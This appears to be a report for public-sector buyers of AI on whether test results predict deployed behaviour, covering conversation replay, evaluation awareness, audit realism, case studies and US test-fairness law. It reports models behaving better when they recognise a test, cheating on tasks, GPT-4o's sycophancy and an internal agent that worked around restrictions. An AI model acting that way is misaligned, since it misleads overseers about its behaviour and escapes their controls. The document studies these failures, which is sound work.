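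Using the same grader before and after release can also hide errors that affect both measurements. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results both times, the forecast may look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high as measured. Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning, so if a model stopped writing down its doubts, as Google's model partly stopped mentioning shortcuts, the forecast and the measured outcome would both fall. Having people read a random sample of real conversations would reveal the first problem, and checking the model's claims against its tool logs would help with the second.

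### Replaying public conversations

People without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share them when they received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

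They also ranked the five models on each behaviour, once by WildChat and once by actual use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 across 18 categories, far more than chance would produce, but the WildChat ranking is still an imprecise guide to any one choice. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, comparing two GPT-5-series models on WildChat identified the better one 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rates estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those estimated from recent private conversations.

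Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six categories they associate with agents as for the other categories. The six are fabricating facts, misstating tool results, concealing uncertainty, claiming unfinished work as complete, promising work in the background, and calculator hacking. The 37-fold figure needs some caution, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must average the errors differently. Larger errors for the six are still plausible, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. Forecasts from public conversations are least accurate for these behaviours, which is unfortunate for an agency that has to buy a "truth-seeking" model, because nearly all of them are forms of dishonesty.

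Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. These results all concern OpenAI's own models, and WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that their conversations predict the behaviour of another company's product equally well.

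### Two explanations for one ranking

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned in each model's replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario, plays the user and the tools over many turns, and tries to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs.

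This is surprising because everyday chats and invented high-stakes scenarios have little in common. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement between such different methods is good convergent evidence. Both methods may detect a broad safety trait, so that models that behave well in ordinary conversations also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. If so, a buyer could learn something about rare, dangerous behaviour from cheap tests of common behaviour.

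The other explanation is that Petri's total mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as hallucinating, complying too readily or following instructions poorly. In that case both methods measure general quality, and their agreement provides no evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

Their data fit both, because they include convergent but not discriminant evidence. Petri's judge also scores separate kinds of misbehaviour, so someone could rank the models on deception and resistance to oversight alone. If that ranking still matched WildChat's, the case for a broad safety trait would be stronger. Adjusting for release date would also help, because models that improve on everything from year to year will rank similarly on almost any two tests. The judge, an OpenAI model, may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely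 changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

Until someone separates the two explanations, a contracting officer can use such a ranking to find models that generally behave better. The ranking should not replace tests for the specific serious failure the agency fears.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the validity of a score if the model behaves differently as a result, because the score then shows only how the model behaves in tests. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to another copy of the model, which had to say whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the first copy's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and for any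 thoughts about oversight.

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

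The few real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The mathematics problems are as recognisable as the scheming tests, but recognising them doesn't help the model solve them. Recognition matters more in a test of honesty, which the model may be able to pass just by knowing what the tester wants.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is disputed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing models' awareness of being evaluated made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding it made such behaviour less common. A small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the same. Peralice added a line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the task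 belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one task.

By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example,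 an agent that thinks the test measures persistence may ignore a warning that it would obey in real work.

These findings may all be right, because they concern different models and tasks. For a buyer, the trouble is that no standard correction exists. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test scenarios, misbehaves at rate a when it recognises them, and at rate u when it does not. The test then shows

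measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u

If a model misbehaves in 4% of test scenarios, and does so a fifth as often when it recognises a test, then its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is 6.7% if it recognised half of the scenarios and 20% if it recognised all of them. If recognising a test makes the model behave worse, that rate is below 4%. Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 4.1% for Fable 5.2, but it is hard to estimate the rate in real work from this figure without knowing how often the model recognised the scenarios and how it behaved when it did.

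Developers publish more about how often models recognise tests than about how this recognition changes their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better than it is. A buyer also cannot easily avoid the problem by changing suppliers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to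 nearly the level of American models within months.

### Making tests more realistic

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, testers can try to remove those details. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to do this with Petri in September. In "critique refinement", the auditing model drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the model under test explains what looks artificial, the auditor revises the drafts, and the copy picks the most realistic one. The other technique, DISH, runs the model inside the coding software that real users have, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools are genuine.

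To measure success, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit transcript half the time.

| Model | Ordinary Petri audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
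| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The techniques helped, but all four models could still usually pick out the audit, and the two that were initially best at it remained the best. In coding tasks, DISH raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, and combining the two techniques worked best for every model. Part of the remaining gap could come from the audits' dramatic subject matter, so the researchers also rebuilt 50 ordinary coding sessions from their opening messages. In those sessions, neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

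Realism can also change what a test measures. Ordinary audits often provoked GPT-5.5 into drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The realistic versions lacked the crude triggers for this, and its score for worrying behaviour fell, while the scores of the other three models rose. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused harm that was stated openly in a scenario but went along with it when it was part of routine work. The realistic audits also followed their instructions less closely, and on GPT-5.5 a measure of this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test may therefore mean that the test no longer contains the situation the buyer was worried about. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that longer audits using similar computing effort uncovered more misbehaviour but were less realistic, so a tester has to decide which matters more.

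Starting from real sessions seems to work better than improving invented ones. Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI employees' coding sessions, using a language model to simulate the tools so that the unreleased model could not damage live systems. When the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, a judge chose the simulated ending as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The judge compared only the last turn, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. The result also depended on records that only the developer and its users have.

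### What replayed conversations cannot reach

A replay can find only what happens in its sample, so it is likely to miss very rare events. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model causes a catastrophe once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case, yet a service with ten million conversations a month would average one a month. Testers have to look for such failures deliberately, using red-teaming and scenarios that make them more likely. OpenAI does not treat simulation as a replacement for these methods, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

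Old conversations also cannot show how people will use something new. When a developer adds a tool, or an agency opens an internal assistant to the public, the context C in B = f(M, S, C) changes and the old sample no longer represents it. Even without such a change, the mix of requests shifts. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may have contributed. Sampling the most recent conversations should reduce this error, but a forecast for a new use would still be largely a guess.

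New companies, and often resellers and integrators, have no comparable data because they don't have many users. An outsider can sometimes measure the outcome directly. Zhang did this for coding agents, using a public collection of sessions and some of the research group Transluce's own traffic. Developers can also let outsiders examine their internal tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well its tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Buyers may learn more about OpenAI's tests from this project, but they will learn nothing about a small competitor's.

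An agency that already uses an assistant can also replay its own logged conversations with each bidder's model. These conversations come from the agency's own staff doing the work the model is being bought for. The agency would have to remove personal and confidential details first and forbid bidders to keep the material. Its sample would also be small. At GPT-5.4's rates in ChatGPT, 5,000 conversations would contain about ten cases of misstated or invented tool results and two of calculator hacking. Ten cases are enough to notice a bidder whose model is several times worse than the others, but not to choose between two that are nearly equal.

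## Cases where good test results did not carry over to use

Five AI products did well in tests but did worse, sometimes much worse, when people used them or outsiders checked them. The public accounts of each case are detailed enough to show which inference failed: from answers to score, from score to disposition, from disposition to the deployed system's behaviour, or from behaviour to decision. The tests of three products measured knowledge or skill rather than a disposition such as honesty, but a buyer reasons from score to use in the same way.

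### Medical advice from chatbots

Language models can pass the written exams for a medical licence, and health services have considered making chatbots the first point of contact for patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They prepared ten everyday medical scenarios with seven doctors. Three of the doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and the other four listed the conditions a patient should consider.

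Given a full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right level of care in 56.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. They also mostly reached the pass mark on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. A health service could easily have concluded from these results that patients would judge their symptoms better with a chatbot than without one.

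Bean and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK either to one of the models or to whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. The people with a chatbot were no better at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
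|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Someone mentions the condition during the conversation | about 69% |
| The user names it in the final answer | below 34.5% |

Results for the model alone did not carry over to the deployed system, because that system includes the user. Information was lost in both directions between user and model. In 16 of 30 transcripts read closely, the user's opening message left out details the model needed. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

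The scoring may explain part of the drop, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition. Users named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances of a match. The scoring does not obviously explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one, since both groups filled in the same form.

A cheaper test with simulated patients would not have given much warning. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Simulated patients and people also did well in different scenarios. The human participants were acting out written scenarios, and real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether users would benefit.

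### Legal research without invented cases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both introduced assistants that search a database of legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from the results. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, described the company's own tests in a reply to critics. Two lawyers graded the assistant's answer to each of hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. By this measure, Westlaw's assistant was about 90% accurate.

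LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching the database first reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for such claims and ran their own test. They registered 202 questions in advance, entered them by hand and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

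LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Westlaw's assistant answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on one in three. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about one in six and gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database.

LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim covered only part of what a lawyer would understand by the term, so the inference from score to trait failed. When someone asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was hallucination-free in the company's sense. Lawyers may find this kind of error harder to catch than an invented case, because they have to read the source to notice it.

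For Westlaw, the cause is less clear. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely ask. About a quarter of the questions contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, and their hallucination rates were also high on general legal research. Dahn did not say how his graders defined an error, and a stricter definition alone could account for much of the difference.

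Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. If errors are equally likely in any stretch of text, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% with 350-word answers, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two products. A lawyer who has to check the whole answer will still care about the rate per answer.

In its *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that it had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes. This is a fair defence of the product's many incomplete answers. But Magesh and colleagues had asked three times for access to the Westlaw assistant, and Thomson Reuters had refused, so the first version of the study could test only the narrower product. The study also tested products as they were in spring 2024 and did not observe lawyers at work.

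### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, built a statistical model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model.

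In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so per 1,000 stays there were roughly 180 alerts, about 22 of them correct, and 70 cases of sepsis. The model therefore missed about two thirds of the cases.

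The model's test score had not measured what it was supposed to measure. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. In effect, the model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and a hospital gains little from a warning about sepsis its doctors already suspect.

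A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital supports this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture.

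In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up. When they counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or related tests, the AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

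A hospital cannot tell from a high AUC alone how useful the alerts will be. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

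### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Expert staff also talked to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the fixed tests generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their doubts.

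OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not publish rates of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

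The first inference to fail was the one from the model's scores to its disposition. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with. That test already ran in the real product with real users, so more realistic testing would not have been enough. OpenAI had also trained this update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training and testing partly rewarded the same thing.

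The experts' unease was the only evidence OpenAI had about sycophancy, but it gave more weight to test results that did not measure sycophancy and released the model. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. A contracting officer whose staff dislike a product that scores well could similarly ask whether any of the tests covered what bothers them.

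### An agent that worked for longer than its tests

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that can work on one problem for hours or days. The model had gone through the company's existing tests, which OpenAI considered sufficient for limited internal use under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up, and that the company paused access.

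In this case, the test results did not predict behaviour in use because the agent ran for longer in use than in the test. A longer run gives an agent more chances to do something it should not. Each step can also look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A test that ends early or judges actions one by one cannot detect these failures.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. A buyer would want this kind of evidence of predictive validity, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. OpenAI also changed the training and the monitoring at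 about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the safer behaviour the test results predicted and how much was due to the monitor.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations where the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but safeguards designed after known incidents should do well on those incidents. OpenAI also saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks between when access was restored and the report, which is stronger evidence because the agent was working on new tasks.

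The sycophancy failure reached the public, while the agent's failure was found inside the company. Both models had a limited trial first, but only the agent's trial included people watching for the behaviour that turned out to matter. An agency that starts with a small pilot needs to decide in advance what its staff will look for.

### A breast-screening trial that supported earlier tests

Good results do sometimes carry over. Some women receive a clear result from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. In 83 cases (19.3%), the system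 gave its highest risk score and marked the right spot, and radiologists could see at least faint signs of the cancer in retrospect.

One of the researchers worked for the system's maker, but the team was cautious. They called the 19.3% reduction theoretical because a radiologist may ignore a correct mark, and because recalling every woman with the highest score would mean recalling about 10% of those screened. At a threshold that would recall 1%, the possible reduction was 4.7%. The researchers asked for a study of how radiologists would use the system in practice.

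*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites. The trial compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a procedure in which AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly received a clear result. In interim results, the AI procedure had also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

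The evidence on interval cancers is less firm. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The trial confirmed that AI could help find more cancers with less work, but it did not confirm that AI reduces interval cancers.

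The trial's design dealt with several of the problems in the other cases. The researchers tested radiologists and AI together, in the procedure a screening programme would use, whereas the medical exams tested a chatbot without its user. Random assignment made the comparison with existing practice fair. The researchers also set the main outcome and its margin in advance and followed the women for two years, so the result did not depend on the AI's assessment of the images or on whether radiologists liked using it.

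The findings may not apply to other countries, other AI systems or less experienced radiologists. Such a trial is also slow. The first women entered in April 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026. A language model developer would have replaced its product many times in that period. Randomised tests can be quicker. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 conversations in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. An agency could run a smaller version with its own staff and tasks before signing a large contract.

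### How common such gaps are

These cases are known because someone investigated them and published the findings. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, and so are most of the products that worked as their tests suggested. The five failures can therefore show how a gap between test results and performance in use arises, but a buyer cannot infer from them that good test results usually mislead. They also do not cover every kind of failure, such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified that undermined the score itself.

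Medical research offers some estimates of how often AI systems do worse on data from a new source. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that reported a system's performance on data from both its original source and elsewhere. Performance fell by 6% on average. In 60 of the studies it fell by 10% or less, and the largest fall was 44%. Another systematic review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, found that 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data and that 24% lost more than 10%. A moderate decline thus seems normal in radiology, and roughly one system in four or five loses more than 10%.

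An average can hide how unpredictable the result is for any one product. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* combined 29 studies of systems that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. On average, the systems detected 92% of cases in studies that used only internal data and 90% in those that used outside data. But the plausible range for a new study with outside data was 32% to 99%. Only nine of the 29 studies used outside data, and researchers who expect a poor result may be less likely to test on it.

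All these reviews measure how well a system performs on new data, which is only part of what changes when people start to use it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots did very well on new scenarios and failed only when people had to use them. For tests of language models' honesty and harmlessness, the closest thing to an estimate of how often good results fail to carry over to use is OpenAI's record of forecasts from simulated deployments, which covers only its own products.

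## Comparing sellers and affected groups fairly

A test may favour one seller's product over an equally good rival, so a contracting officer comparing five truthfulness scores needs to know whether the test was fair to all five products. A product may also do as well in use as in its tests and still serve some people much better than others. An agency that will use the winning product to screen job applicants or answer the public therefore needs to know whether it works equally well for different groups. American courts and test-makers have argued since the 1960s about a closely related problem, the fairness of tests for jobs and college places.

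### Griggs and the Uniform Guidelines

Duke Power, an electricity company, required employees to have a high school education or pass a standardised general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had been shown to relate to job performance. Lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971) the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Good intentions did not excuse requirements that acted as "built-in headwinds" against a group and were unrelated to performance. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for the unequal effects of a neutral rule, originated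 in this case.

The Court let employers keep a test on which one group does worse if they showed that it related to the job, so validity evidence became a legal defence. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which specified what evidence was acceptable. If a selection procedure had an adverse impact on a group, the employer had to validate it in one of three ways. The last column of this table adds a rough equivalent for someone buying an AI system.

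| Kind of validity | What the employer had to show | Equivalent for an AI purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work | Scores predict the rate of false statements in use |
| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | The questions come from the agency's own tasks |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | The score measures truthfulness, and this use requires truthfulness |

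Construct validity has two requirements, and a seller's honesty score usually comes with no evidence that it meets either. Messick criticized the practice of choosing among types of validity.

In 1989 the Supreme Court moved the burden of proof on job-relatedness to the people suing, and Congress returned it to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An applicant must now show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question" and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Because the defence applies to a particular position, the same screening product may be lawful for one job and unlawful for another, which is broadly consistent with Kane's account of validity.

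### The law in late 2026

Griggs is still precedent and the 1991 statute is still in force, but the executive branch has largely turned against the doctrine and the Guidelines. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

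The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution forbids. Its leading example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore treats a disparate impact only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Under that standard, a general intelligence test like Duke Power's might well survive.

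The opinion also criticizes the Guidelines as too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A small employer could reasonably find that excessive. But that is an argument about what the law should require, and an employer that skips the validation study still doesn't know whether its test works.

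The opinion does not bind courts. It neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An employer that uses an AI screener to reject applicants can still face a disparate-impact suit, though federal enforcers are unlikely to bring one.

Federal agencies are moving to drop the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has deleted its references to them, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has put rescinding them on its regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring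 guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Anyone who plans to rely on the Guidelines should first check whether the EEOC has rescinded them.

An agency that buys software to screen its own applicants still needs much of the same evidence, because OPM kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, thinks the old law's question, "does it actually measure what the job requires?", suits a machine that scores résumés. Burrows regards the administration's policy as an attack on a basic protection, so Burrows and the administration disagree about who should have to answer that question and how thoroughly.

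### Cleary's definition and a worked example

A job-related test can still be unfair, because it can predict performance well overall and be wrong about one group. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966; restated in a 1968 journal article) defines this kind of bias precisely, using a single line that predicts everyone's outcome from their score. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts too low for its members, and biased in their favour if it consistently predicts too high. Cleary compared the entrance-test scores and college grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the lines fitted separately to each group. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

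Suppose an agency buys a product that gives each job applicant a high or low score. The agency has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and fewer people in Group 2 have had the training the job requires. The figures are invented.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 75 | 25 |
| of whom would succeed in the job | 60 | 20 |
| Low scorers | 25 | 75 |
| of whom would succeed in the job | 5 | 15 |
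| All who would succeed | 65 | 35 |

A high score means an 80% chance of success in either group, and a low score means a 20% chance. Predictions based on the scores are not consistently too high or too low for either group, so the product is fair by Cleary's definition. The agency hires everyone with a high score, 75 people from Group 1 and 25 from Group 2.

The cut-off satisfies Cleary's standard but is unfair by the one R. L. Thorndike proposed in 1971, under which the number of people a test selects from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Here the agency hires 75 people from a group in which 65 would succeed, a ratio of 1.15, and 25 from a group in which 35 would succeed, a ratio of 0.71.

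Under Thorndike's rule, the agency would fill the same 100 vacancies with 65 people from Group 1 and 35 from Group 2. It would have to turn away ten high scorers from Group 1 and take ten low scorers from Group 2. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Her rule requires about 55 hires from Group 1 and 45 from Group 2.

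| | One cut-off for all | Thorndike's rule | Cole's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired from Group 1 and Group 2 | 75 and 25 | 65 and 35 | 55 and 45 |
| Share of those hired who succeed | 80% and 80% | 80% and 63% | 80% and 53% |
| Hired for each person who would succeed | 1.15 and 0.71 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.85 and 1.29 |
| Chance of selection for those who would succeed | 92% and 57% | 80% and 63% | 68% and 69% |
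| Successful hires in total | 80 | 74 | 68 |

With one cut-off, a capable applicant from Group 2 has a 57% chance of getting the job, while an equally capable one from Group 1 has a 92% chance. Cole's rule makes these chances almost equal, but the agency gets 12 fewer successful employees, and some applicants lose to people with lower scores. Each column is fair to some of the people involved, but the 1991 Act forbids American employers to reach the second or third column by setting a different cut-off for each racial group.

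### Darlington's comparison

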